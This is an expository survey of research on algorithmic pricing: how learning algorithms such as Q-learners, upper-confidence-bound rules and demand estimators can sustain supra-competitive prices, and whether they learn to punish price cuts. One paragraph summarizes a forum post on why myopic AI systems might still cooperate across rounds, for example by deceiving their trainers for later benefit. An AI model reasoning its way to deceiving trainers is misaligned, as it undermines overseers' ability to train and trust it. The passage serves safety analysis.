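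Two sellers without swap regret can't keep prices high. Suppose seller A keeps charging v, the highest price that either seller keeps charging, and v is above $2. If seller B sometimes charges v in the same month, A earns v/2 in those months and could have earned more, v − 1, by charging $1 less. The lower price would lose A nothing in the other months, because B was already undercutting it. If B never charges v in the same month, A earns nothing at v and could have earned something by charging $1. Either way A has swap regret, so v can't be above $2.

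*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for sellers with equal costs and any demand that doesn't rise with the price. In a duopoly, both sellers must have no swap regret. If one of them merely has no regret, high prices can last in some markets. With three or more sellers, two with no swap regret are enough to bring prices down. Sellers that merely have no regret also find it harder to keep prices high as their number grows. In the markets Maiti and colleagues computed, the most such sellers could earn was negligible when there were more than five of them.

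Hartline proposes defining competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret. A seller can meet this definition without its rivals' cooperation, and a regulator can test for it using price data, without seeing the seller's code. The test can give the wrong answer if the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, because a high price could look like competitive pricing by a seller with higher costs.

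High prices between no-regret learners are possible but not necessarily likely. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. Such an algorithm would not keep following the cycle in the table, because a constant price of $10 would have earned only $5 over the three months, half as much as a constant price of $5. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two mean-based no-regret sellers end up at the competitive price when all customers buy from the cheaper one. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) prove in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that mean-based algorithms also reach the static Nash outcome in this kind of market when they see only the profits from prices they charged. Their result is the best evidence for extending the argument to own-payoff learning, though it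 covers only one family of algorithms and a market where a small price cut wins every customer.

### What undercutting seems to earn

The argument assumes that a firm that doesn't fear retaliation will undercut its rival if doing so would raise its profit. This requires the firm to know that undercutting is profitable. In the proof for δ = 0, that knowledge comes from assuming equilibrium, which requires each firm to respond optimally to what its rival actually does.

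Suppose instead that each firm in the quantity duopoly has δ = 0 and believes that its rival will match its output this month. It then expects a profit of q(300 − 2q) from making q units, so it makes 75. This is the cartel output, and each firm sees its rival match it, as expected. A firm would learn that its belief was wrong if it made 112.5 units, but it sees no reason to try. In Cho and Williams' model, two firms that maximize only current profit repeatedly raise their prices to cartel levels because they come to hold a similar belief. The price is above the competitive level, but no threat sustains it, so this is not deterrence-based collusion.

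Some AI safety researchers hope that systems with δ = 0 would not cooperate across rounds, for example by deceiving their trainers now so that they or their successors benefit later. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, explains why they might cooperate anyway. In its main example, a system can press a button that gives it 1 unit of reward and takes 10 from the system in the next round. A system that ignores the future should press it, but if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned the same way, it may treat its own restraint as evidence that the predecessor also held back, and so not press. It may also hold back if the loss falls on later rounds and it might already be in one of them. The post adds that training a system on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current round.

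Even learners with no beliefs about their rivals can miss the gain from undercutting if they see only their own profits. Hartline shows that an algorithm with this limited feedback can still achieve no regret, but it has to keep trying every price. One method divides the profit from each price by the probability of choosing that price. If the algorithm charges $5 only once in a hundred months on average, it counts that month's profit a hundred times, to make up for the months in which it learned nothing about $5. An algorithm without this correction may try a low price a few times in bad conditions, underestimate the profit from that price and stop charging it. In *Learning to Charge More*, firms that use Q-learning can settle permanently on high prices.

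## How learners without threats can reach high prices

Q-learning sellers can settle on high prices even if they care only about current profit and have no way to punish a rival. Asker and colleagues simulated sellers with δ = 0 and no memory of past prices.

### Undervalued low prices

Two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 a unit. Each period, customers buy one unit from the cheaper seller if it charges 10 or less, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 10. In the static Nash outcomes, both sellers charge 2.03 or both charge 2.13, the two lowest available prices above cost.

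Each seller stores a value W(p) for each of 100 possible prices and always charges the price with the highest value. After earning a profit π at price p, it replaces that price's value with

0.1π + 0.9W(p)

and leaves the other 99 values alone. The values start at random between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn. The value of any price therefore falls when a seller first tries it, and the seller soon moves on to another.

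In 100 simulated markets, the sellers settled on a median price of 8.34 and never on a price below 5.06. When the sellers instead learned synchronously, updating all 100 values each period, the price fell to 2.13 in every market after about 105 periods.

To see why the simpler sellers get stuck, suppose both charge 8. Each sells half a unit and earns (8 − 2)/2 = 3. By charging 7.9, a seller would win the whole market and earn 5.9. But suppose that each time the seller tried 7.9 in the past, its rival was charging less, so the seller sold nothing and cut its estimate of the value of 7.9 by a tenth. An estimate that began at 15 would fall to about 2.8 after 16 failures. That is less than the 3 the seller earns by charging 8, so it has no reason to try 7.9 again. If its estimates for all other prices are also below 3, and the same is true for the rival, both sellers charge 8 forever.

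A seller that updates the values of all its prices would calculate each period that a price of 7.9 could have earned 5.9. The value of 7.9 would soon exceed that of 8, and the seller would undercut. Asker and colleagues prove that two such sellers with δ = 0 can settle only at a static Nash outcome. Sellers that update only the value of the price they charged can settle at any price.

Sellers are more likely to settle on high prices because the values start high and drift down. Two sellers that both charge 8 earn 3 each, so they stay there once every other value has fallen below 3. Two that both charge 4 earn only 1 each, so they stay only once every other value has fallen below 1, and by then they have probably settled on a higher price. In one simulated market, the sellers matched each other's price 22 times before settling on 8.89 in period 1,645.

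Extra sellers make this much less likely, since a high price lasts only if none of them charges less.

| Number of sellers | Median price | Markets that settled above the static Nash level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.84 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 19.9% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.1% |

The decline is slower when sellers offer different products, because a small price cut no longer wins every customer. With six such sellers, about 61 percent of markets still settled above the static Nash level. Two firms that choose quantities can also get stuck at high prices. In a market with a competitive price of 4.67 and a monopoly price of 6, the median price they settled at was 5.84.

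Random experiments bring prices down only partway. Asker and colleagues had two sellers charge random prices some of the time during the first 10,000 periods. In the version with the most experiments, sellers were still choosing about 40 percent of their prices at random at the end of those periods, yet they later settled at a median price of 4.15. Prices fell further when sellers knew only that demand falls as the price rises. A seller that sells nothing at 6 then knows it would also have sold nothing at 7, so it can lower the value it assigns to 7 without trying it. These sellers settled between 2.03 and 3.84, and did so at least ten times faster.

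Patience raises prices further, though most of the increase occurs without it. In a version with 25 possible prices, the median price was 8.34 with δ = 0 and no memory, 8.75 with δ = 0 when sellers could respond to last period's prices, and 10 when they could do so and δ was 0.95. With δ at 0.95, even sellers that updated every value settled at a median of 6.25. They could calculate what another price would have earned that period, but not how the rival would have responded later. Whether patient learners discover punishments is a separate question.

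### Learners that experiment in step

Sellers can also misjudge their options if they keep trying all of them but tend to try the same ones at the same time. Take the simplified duopoly, where each firm makes 75 or 100 units, and suppose firm 1 judges each output by the average profit it has earned there. Let x be the share of firm 1's months at 75 units in which its rival also made 75, and let y be the share of its months at 100 in which its rival also made 100. Firm 1's average profit is then 9,375 + 1,875x at 75 units and 12,500 − 2,500y at 100. The smaller output looks better if

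3x + 4y > 5.

If the firms choose independently, the rival is as likely to make 75 units when firm 1 makes 75 as when it makes 100. Then y = 1 − x and the left side is 4 − x, so 100 always looks better. But if the firms match each other in more than 5/7 (about 71 percent) of their months at each output, 75 looks better, even though firm 1 could have earned more in any single month by making 100. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) call this matching "synchronicity" and prove that, whatever the payoffs, learners of this kind can't come to prefer the high price unless their choices are positively correlated.

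Firms need no contact to fall into step. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied sellers that use the upper confidence bound rule, a standard method for running experiments. The rule picks the option with the highest index,

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has tried that option. The second term is a bonus that sends the seller back to options it has neglected.

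Suppose that in the simplified duopoly, with profits suitably rescaled, firm 1 starts with 75 units and firm 2 with 100. The rule makes each firm try both outputs once, so they swap in the second month. Each has now earned 9,375 from making 75 units and 12,500 from making 100. Their records are identical and the rule involves no further randomness, so they make the same choice in every later month. From then on, each firm earns 11,250 when both make 75 units and 10,000 when both make 100. After four trials of each output, the average profit is 10,781 for 75 units and 10,625 for 100. The bonus occasionally sends both firms back to 100 units, but always in the same month, so neither earns 12,500 again.

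Hansen and colleagues prove that when two such sellers choose between a high and a low price, the share of periods in which they charge the low price approaches zero. The proof assumes that profits contain no random noise. With enough noise, the sellers' records differ and they experiment at different times. The paper's simulations used 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80, and ran for two million periods.

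| Largest random error, relative to the strongest signal | Median price at the end | Markets where the two prices were within a cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

The link also disappeared when sellers deliberately chose a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise charged the price with the best average. The median was then 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

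Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Amazon prices from 2014 and 2015. Among 830 products, the prices of the two leading sellers tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. Where demand seemed steadiest, the two sellers' prices were more correlated with each other and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but the data don't show which sellers used algorithms, and steadiness is only inferred from how regularly customers left reviews.

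Randomness reliably prevents collusion only if it continues. Douglas and colleagues prove that two learners that keep making a fixed share of their choices at random can't settle permanently on the high price. If they instead experiment at random for a set time and then commit to whichever price did better, they may both commit to the high one, although the chance of this falls exponentially with the length of the experiment.

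When firms gradually experiment less, the outcome depends on the payoffs. Early on, both firms in the simplified duopoly usually make 100 units, so the average profit from 100 drops to about 10,000. They try 75 only occasionally, and by Douglas and colleagues' approximation, the rival is also trying 75 in about a quarter of those trials. A firm that makes 75 earns 11,250 if its rival does too and 9,375 if its rival makes 100, so its average profit from 75 is about 9,844, and the firms usually stay at 100. If each firm earned more than 11,875 when both made 75, then 75 would look better and they would usually switch. Early competition can therefore lead to a high price, because both firms learn that competing is less profitable.

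At the other extreme, two identical learners that use no randomness always end up at the high price. Learners that don't match exactly can also reach it. When Douglas and colleagues gave two upper-confidence-bound learners different exploration settings, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games ended with both preferring the high price. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 percent ended that way.

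Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a link between firms' learning that persists even when the firms experiment randomly and independently. Their learners, like those of Asker and colleagues, give recent profits a fixed weight and update only the action they took. While both firms make 75 units, an occasional trial of 100 earns 12,500, so the estimated value of 100 rises until one firm switches. The other firm then earns 9,375 from 75 and soon switches too. With both at 100, each earns 10,000, and the estimated value of 100 falls quickly. The firms now seldom try 75, so its estimated value barely changes and still largely reflects the months when both made 75. Once the estimated value of 100 drops below that of 75, the firms return to 75 at about the same time.

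Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The firms go through irregular cycles and cooperate most of the time. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the cycles appear when the rate of experimentation is moderate. They disappear if the learner updates the values of all actions equally fast, for example by calculating what the other action would have earned.

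This differs from Douglas and colleagues' result that lasting randomness prevents high prices, because their learners average all past profits equally. Each new month therefore changes the values less as the record grows, so the values can't keep swinging. Douglas and colleagues also count only learners that come to prefer the high price permanently, which excludes cycles.

### Trial and error

Firms can reach the cartel output with a much simpler rule that involves no estimates. *Through Trial & Error to Collusion* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) studies firms that change their output by one unit each period. A firm continues in the same direction if its profit rose after the last change and reverses if its profit fell. It needs no information about demand, costs or rivals.

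Suppose both firms in the original duopoly make 100 units and both happen to cut to 99. The price rises to 102 and each earns 10,098, up from 10,000, so both cut again. Profits keep rising until each firm makes 75 units and earns 11,250. At 74 units, each firm's profit falls to 11,248, so both start raising output. Profit falls again at 76, so both reverse again, and from then on they move back and forth between 74 and 76.

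The result depends on both firms moving at the same time. If firm 1 alone cut to 99 units, its profit would fall to 9,999 and it would raise its output again. When both cut, each firm's profit also reflects the other's cut, although neither firm knows that. They end up producing what they would if each believed its rival would match its output, as in the example at the end of the last section.

The firms also reach high prices if they start in opposite directions. Suppose firm 1 raises its output to 101 units and firm 2 cuts its output to 99. The price is still 100, so firm 1's profit rises to 10,100 and firm 2's falls to 9,900. Firm 1 therefore keeps expanding and firm 2 reverses. Next month they make 102 and 100 units, the price drops to 98, and both lose profit. Both then reverse and begin to cut output together, with firm 1 always making two units more than firm 2.

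The smaller firm stops gaining from output cuts sooner because it sells fewer units at the higher price. When firm 2 gets down to 74 units, its profit stops rising and it picks its next direction at random. Firm 1, at 76, is still gaining and keeps cutting. If firm 2 raises its output, both firms reach 75. Over the next two months their moves become synchronized, and then their outputs rise and fall together around the cartel level.

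Huck and colleagues prove that two firms reach a collusive outcome under fairly general conditions if they occasionally make mistakes. In their simulations, markets of up to ten firms always reached this outcome when firms made such mistakes. Without mistakes, a fifth of the ten-firm markets got stuck in other cycles. Unequal step sizes change only how the firms divide the market. If one duopolist changed its output by two units at a time, total output would still approach 150, but that firm would make about 100 units and its rival about 50.

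Real people follow the rule only loosely. In an earlier experiment by Huck and colleagues, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 80 percent of participants' changes, but participants often moved by more than one unit, and total output stayed far from the collusive level. The rule may need far more time to produce collusion than most experiments allow, since pairs approached full collusion in the 1,200-period experiment described in the previous section.

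### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Businesses often estimate demand by fitting a line to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price it predicts will be most profitable. Many leave out competitors' prices because these are hard to collect or the simpler model is easier to estimate. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of best-selling Amazon products used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

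Suppose two sellers with no costs offer competing but different products. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 120 − 2p + r units. In the static Nash outcome both charge 40, and their joint profit is highest when both charge 60. If one seller alone raises its price by a dollar, it loses two sales. But suppose that in the past, when its price was a dollar higher, the rival's was ρ dollars higher on average. In the seller's records, each extra dollar then appears to lose only 2 − ρ sales. As Hansen and colleagues explain in an appendix, a seller that can't see the rival's price can't distinguish the effect of that price from random noise.

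When both sellers charge p, each sells 120 − p units. A seller that believes it loses 2 − ρ sales per dollar is content with its price only if (2 − ρ)p = 120 − p, or

p = 120/(3 − ρ).

With no correlation (ρ = 0), the price is 40, the competitive level. It rises to 48 at ρ = 0.5 and to the monopoly price of 60 at ρ = 1. Each seller's demand curve fits its own data well and is inaccurate only as a prediction of what would happen if that seller changed its price alone.

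Economists have known since at least 2015 that sellers using this method can get stuck at high prices. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt showed this by constructing short price histories that lead to high prices, but they left open whether ordinary histories would too. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that they often do. In its model, sellers first vary their prices at random, independently of each other, and then use their estimates to set prices.

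Suppose both sellers in the example start with prices around 20. Their early prices are uncorrelated, so each correctly estimates that it loses two sales for every one-dollar increase, and raises its price to about 35. Both sellers' records now contain an early period when both prices were low and a later one when both were higher, so the prices have become correlated. Each seller therefore underestimates how many sales it loses by raising its price, and raises it again. This keeps the prices moving together, so the correlation lasts.

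Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level if the sellers' average starting prices are similar and either all above or all below that level. With two sellers, this covers at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages. If the averages are equal and the initial variation is small, sellers that start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price eventually reach the monopoly price, and sellers that start between the two stay where they are. In the example, a start at 20 leads to 60 and a start at 50 leads to 50. If one seller starts well above the competitive price and the other well below, their prices may at first move in opposite directions, and they are not guaranteed to end up above the competitive level.

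Baek and colleagues found the same result when they simulated apartment rents in Greater Boston, using demand estimates from that market. Rents quickly rose above the competitive benchmark from a wide range of starting points. The effect was again strongest when firms started with similar prices on the same side of the benchmark.

These sellers stop experimenting after the initial phase, so their prices later vary mostly by moving up or down together. If they kept adding independent random changes, ρ would shrink towards zero and the price would move towards 40. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove that prices converge to the competitive level if all sellers ignore their rivals but never reduce their experiments. If the experiments fade, prices can settle almost anywhere in a continuous range. Of three simulated markets where experiments faded at the rate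 best for a monopolist, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between.

### Whether better algorithms would compete

In all these markets, at least one firm could have raised its current profit by charging less or producing more. Many economists would therefore call the high prices a failure to optimize and expect better algorithms to remove them. Good evidence supports this view. Asker and colleagues' sellers competed fully once they could calculate the profits from other prices, and almost fully once they used the fact that demand slopes down. Wu and Zeevi find that a seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand estimate learns the true demand, brings the market to the competitive outcome and earns more than sellers that leave those prices out.

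A firm may earn less by adopting a better algorithm. When Asker and colleagues let only one of the two sellers calculate the profits from other prices, both ended up at a price of 2.13, where each earns less than 0.07 a period. Two sellers using the simple algorithm earn 3.17 each at a price of 8.34. A firm that expects its rival to use the simple algorithm therefore does better in the long run by using it too, and if the rival uses the better one, the choice makes no difference. But an owner who keeps the simple algorithm for this reason is thinking ahead, so the owner has the patience that the software lacks.

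Wu and Zeevi reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of choice. In their market, each seller does best by modelling its rivals, whatever the others do. A simple seller that varies its price much more than the others learns to price well while they keep losing money, so every simple seller has a reason to experiment more. If the experiments never fade, prices fall to the competitive level, and the cost of experimenting leaves simple sellers with less than the competitive profit. Asker and colleagues' simple sellers don't experiment after they settle, and nothing in their market upsets the high price. Whether firms would replace simple algorithms therefore depends on whether those algorithms can hold a high price, which is least likely in markets with noisy demand, many sellers or continuing experiments.

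It is also unclear which algorithm is better for a seller that doesn't know it has a rival. Permanent random experiments protect against high prices, but Douglas and colleagues point out that they are wasteful in a stable market, where the seller keeps giving up profit for information it no longer needs. Textbooks advise experimenting less over time or using a rule such as the upper confidence bound. This advice is sound for a lone seller, but when two sellers follow it, they can drift to a high price.

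The simulations by Hansen, Banchio, Asker and their colleagues, which date from 2021 to 2023, show how simple learners can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often firms' current software does. Asker and colleagues' simple sellers also needed up to 4,600 periods to settle, which is about seven weeks if prices change every 15 minutes and more than 12 years if they change daily. The demand-estimation results from 2026 are more worrying because businesses already use the method and because high prices appeared quickly in the Boston simulations. Correcting the estimation error in those simulations requires data on rivals' prices, which a firm may not have. High prices can also survive when one of the sellers optimizes fully, so they don't always depend on every seller being a simple learner.

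The sellers in these markets don't punish or reward each other, so they aren't colluding in Harrington's sense, and Asker and colleagues say that their results match no economic definition of collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, which uses "collusion" more broadly, reports Hartline's view that some of these outcomes are better described as unilateral non-competitive behavior. That description suits a seller whose pricing a regulator can fault without looking at any other seller's. It fits Asker and colleagues' market less well, because one careful seller was enough to bring the price there down to 2.13, so the high price needed both sellers to be careless.

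The label matters most when regulators choose a remedy. Some economists have proposed banning algorithms that respond to competitors' prices, which would make threats harder to carry out. Douglas and colleagues note that such a ban would not stop learners that never see those prices. It could also backfire if it kept sellers from using rivals' prices to estimate demand, because that information leads Wu and Zeevi's sellers to compete.

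## Whether learners that value the future learn to punish

A ban on algorithms that respond to competitors' prices would do the most good if algorithms use those responses to punish. Most sellers in the last section could not punish, because they had no memory of rivals' prices or gave later profits no weight. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that remember rivals' prices and value future profits, and concluded that they learn to punish price cuts. Researchers who have repeated the experiment agree that prices end up high, but disagree about whether the sellers learn to punish.

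### Patient Q-learners

Two sellers offer competing but different products that cost 1 a unit. In the static Nash outcome both charge about 1.47, and their joint profit is highest at about 1.92. The sellers' programs are the Q-learners described earlier, with a one-period memory and 15 prices to choose from, here between 1.43 and 1.97. Each program stores 3,375 values, one for each price in each of its 225 situations. After charging a price, it replaces that price's value in the current situation with

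0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest value in the next situation).

The 0.95 is the discount factor, δ. If the rival tends to charge a low price after a price cut, the values in the next situation are low, which reduces the value of cutting the price. A program can therefore learn to avoid retaliation without a model of the rival.

The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually experiment less. With the main settings, random experiments alone update each value about 20 times. A run ends when neither program has changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, which usually takes several hundred thousand periods or more.

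Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn the static Nash profit and 100 percent if they earn the monopoly profit. It averaged 85 percent over 1,000 runs with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

If threats support these prices, prices should fall when the programs lose patience or memory, and they did. The profit gain fell smoothly as δ fell. At δ = 0.35, slightly below the critical value of about 0.4 for grim trigger in this market, it was only 16 percent. Even that overstates the collusion, because the static Nash price was not among the 15 available, and sellers that both chose the next price up would already have a profit gain of about 12 percent. Patient programs with no memory also had a profit gain only slightly above that 12 percent.

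Below δ = 0.35 the profit gain rose again a little, which deterrence can't explain. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also makes the programs overwrite old information faster. Asker and colleagues' sellers with δ = 0 ended up much further above the competitive price than Calvano and colleagues' programs did, probably because they experimented differently. Asker and colleagues' sellers dropped a price for good once its estimated value fell too low, whereas the programs kept testing every price at random for a long time. When Calvano and colleagues gave their patient programs high starting values and no random experiments, the programs colluded almost perfectly, so sellers can reach similar prices in quite different ways.

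### After a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested directly for punishment by forcing one program in each trained pair to undercut its rival for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most against the rival's usual price. Both programs then went back to their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in the next period, and the two prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. If both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, to 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that was forced to undercut lost more in the price war than it had gained. Its discounted profit typically fell by 3 to 4 percent.

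After a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues think this is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point, but natural if the programs were punishing. They also varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, and found that profits were higher in settings with harsher price wars (a correlation of 0.76).

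In about half the runs, they report, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's along the path the two followed. Across all runs, programs lost an average of only 0.2 percent of their profit by not playing a best reply. But the strategies were very rarely subgame perfect, so most programs would have done better by behaving differently in situations they no longer reached.

### Punishment that fades as the price recovers

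These programs saw exactly what their rivals charged. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) tests similar programs in Green and Porter's model of noisy prices. The market is the familiar duopoly, in which each firm makes 100 units under competition and 75 in a cartel, but the price is now either 290 or 310 minus total output, with equal probability. The programs choose among 15 outputs from 70 to 105. Some remember both firms' last outputs. Others remember only the last price, so they can't tell weak demand from a rival's overproduction.

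| Profit gain | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Programs remember both outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Programs remember only the price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

With steady demand, total output can be inferred from the price, and programs that remembered only the price did better than those that remembered both outputs, perhaps because they had far fewer situations to learn about. Random demand lowered their profit gain by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for programs that remembered both outputs. The difference of 8.9 points is the effect of not knowing why the price fell. When demand varied more widely, between 250 and 350, programs that remembered only the price still had a profit gain of 72 percent.

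A program that remembers only the last price can't count the periods of a price war, so a simple trigger price would leave it stuck in one. The programs in the simulations avoided this by producing more when the last price was lower, so their response weakened as the price recovered. Calvano and colleagues describe the strength of the punishment as a substitute for keeping track of time.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that demand is steady and each firm makes 84 units, plus 0.4 units for every dollar by which last month's price fell below 132. Normally the price is 132 and each firm earns 11,088. If firm 1 cheats by making 108 units, the price falls to 108. The next month both firms make 93.6 units and the price rises to 112.8, then to 116.6 and 119.7 in the months after. The gap below 132 shrinks by a fifth every month, so the price war fades without either firm keeping track of how long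 it has lasted. If each firm added half a unit or more per dollar, the gap would never close.

Firm 1 gains 576 by cheating, but at δ = 0.95 the price war that follows costs it about 1,815 in present value. No other deviation is profitable either, so the two rules form a Nash equilibrium in which each firm gets 87 percent of the extra profit it would earn in a full cartel. The rules are not subgame perfect, because once a war has started, a firm would gain by cutting its output faster than its rule allows and so bringing the high price back sooner.

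### The most profitable way to cheat

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched off learning and examined the finished strategies. On average the price was 67 percent of the way from the static Nash level to the monopoly level, a measure they call the collusion index. They also confirmed the result of the forced price cut, finding that undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average the seller that undercut gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 in later periods.

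But the seller in this test can depart from its learned strategy for only one period. It then returns to that strategy and takes part in the price war, which a seller trying to exploit its rival would not have to do. A rival that has stopped learning responds according to a fixed table, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best plan against it for that period and every later one. Switching to that plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best reply, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

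These findings are compatible with the failure of the one-period cut. By the single-deviation principle, if no one-period deviation from a strategy is profitable in any situation, including the middle of a price war, then no multi-period deviation is profitable either. The forced cut tests one-period deviations only at the prices the sellers have settled on.

The audit is harder to reconcile with the earlier report that about half the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that Calvano and colleagues measured only what a program could gain by changing one choice and then returning to its learned strategy. If so, the results can be consistent. The loss that Calvano and colleagues report averages 1.8 percent over all 225 situations, but a program that changes its full plan can make a gain of that kind every period, which at δ = 0.95 is worth 20 times as much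 as making it once. But Calvano and colleagues say they compared the learned strategy with the best reply to the rival's strategy. If they meant the best full plan, the two studies disagree sharply, because the earlier study found such equilibria in about half its runs and the audit found one in only one pair out of 1,024.

Differences in training explain part of the gap. The audited programs trained for a fixed two million periods, and play restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan against those programs still gained 10.4 percent.

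### What sets off the response

Another test in the audit forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, which helps the rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, much as it did after being undercut. Epivent and Lambin found the same thing earlier, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge.

Equilibrium theory allows a cartel to start a price war because a member charged too much. In Abreu's simple penal codes, any departure from the agreed path can set off the punishment. Epivent and Lambin accept this but say that nobody has documented a human cartel that behaves this way. Price wars that follow a price increase count against the idea that the programs understand undercutting, but a threat can deter undercutting even if it also covers harmless departures.

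The recovery after a price war is weak evidence that the sellers have learned to punish. In 89 percent of the audited pairs, all 225 situations eventually lead back to the same prices or the same short cycle of prices, so the sellers would return to them after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 percent of their runs, and took it as a sign that cooperation is robust. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, and these untrained pairs also returned to their starting prices in 70 percent of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

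Den Boer and colleagues (also summarized by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso) showed that the whole pattern, in which a rival cuts its price, prices recover and the deviation loses money, can appear even when the strategies are neither an equilibrium nor a scheme of rewards and punishments. A conclusive test has to check every deviation. Den Boer and colleagues did this for sellers with two prices, and the audit's calculation of the best plan does it for sellers with 15.

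### New partners

A threat that a program learns might work against any rival, or only against the program it trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs, with learning still off, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They also matched each program with a grim-trigger rival that started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs had undercut this rival and set off a permanent return to competition.

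The programs' tables could hold better strategies, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the failures. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand in the same format, one that eventually stops punishing and one that never does, and both worked as intended against a scripted rival. The programs stop experimenting as they settle down, and then they learn almost nothing about situations away from their usual prices.

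Calvano and colleagues had matched their programs with new partners too, but let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. The researchers concluded that coordination is almost entirely specific to the pair.

These tests weaken the case for punishment less than they seem to. An equilibrium strategy only has to be a best reply to the rival it actually faces. Two human cartel members with different ideas about the trigger price can also end up in a long price war, even though both are ready to punish. A program that settled on 1.78 with its old partner has little experience of a rival that holds steady at another price, so it may undercut that rival more because the situation is unfamiliar than because it is indifferent to retaliation.

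The profitable plans are much harder to explain away, because a seller can ordinarily be expected to look for them, and a threat that doesn't deter them doesn't make collusion an equilibrium. Still, in most pairs the rival's response turns an otherwise profitable price cut into a loss, so it is too strong to say that these programs have learned no punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence "incomplete". They suggest that the programs have reached a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs fit what it observes but may be wrong about actions it never tries. If so, the high price lasts partly because neither program finds the better plan.

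Their conclusions cover one learning method in one market, and some details depend on the training. When training time was held fixed, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100, as we would expect if the programs had too little experience away from their usual prices. Calvano and colleagues, who let their programs run until they settled, still found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices.

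### Faster learners

Q-learning is slow because it updates one value at a time. Frick tested a newer method that uses neural networks, so the result of charging one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. Learning took about 50,000 periods in the same market, where Q-learning typically takes about a million. The average profit gain was lower, at about 30 percent. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36 percent of tests, though when a cut was profitable, the seller usually gained no more than a few hundredths of a percent. Most of the unprofitable cuts were also unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five periods.

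Where the programs did punish, they cut prices sharply for one period and then raised them in small matching steps, so they again did not need to count. In one run Frick examined closely, the sellers forgave small departures but stayed near the competitive price after large ones. That response depends on what the other seller did, unlike the automatic return in most of the audited pairs.

Another modern method reached a profit gain above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, but its programs charged high prices whatever the rival did. Faster learning therefore doesn't always produce threats of punishment, and in this comparison the programs without such threats were more profitable.

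### Taking the threat away

Researchers can also try to remove a program's response to defection, rather than provoke it, and see whether prices fall. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, measure how much a program's behaviour depends on whether its rival recently defected. For each price, they take the absolute difference between the probability that the program chooses it after a defection and the probability that it does so after cooperation. They then add up these differences and halve the total. The result is 0 if the program behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if the two cases have no prices in common.

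They then trained Q-learners with a penalty proportional to this number. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. Next they added to the learners' records made-up experiences in which a seller undercut its rival and the rival did nothing. These experiences had little effect alone, but together with the penalty they reduced the profit gain from 88 percent to almost zero.

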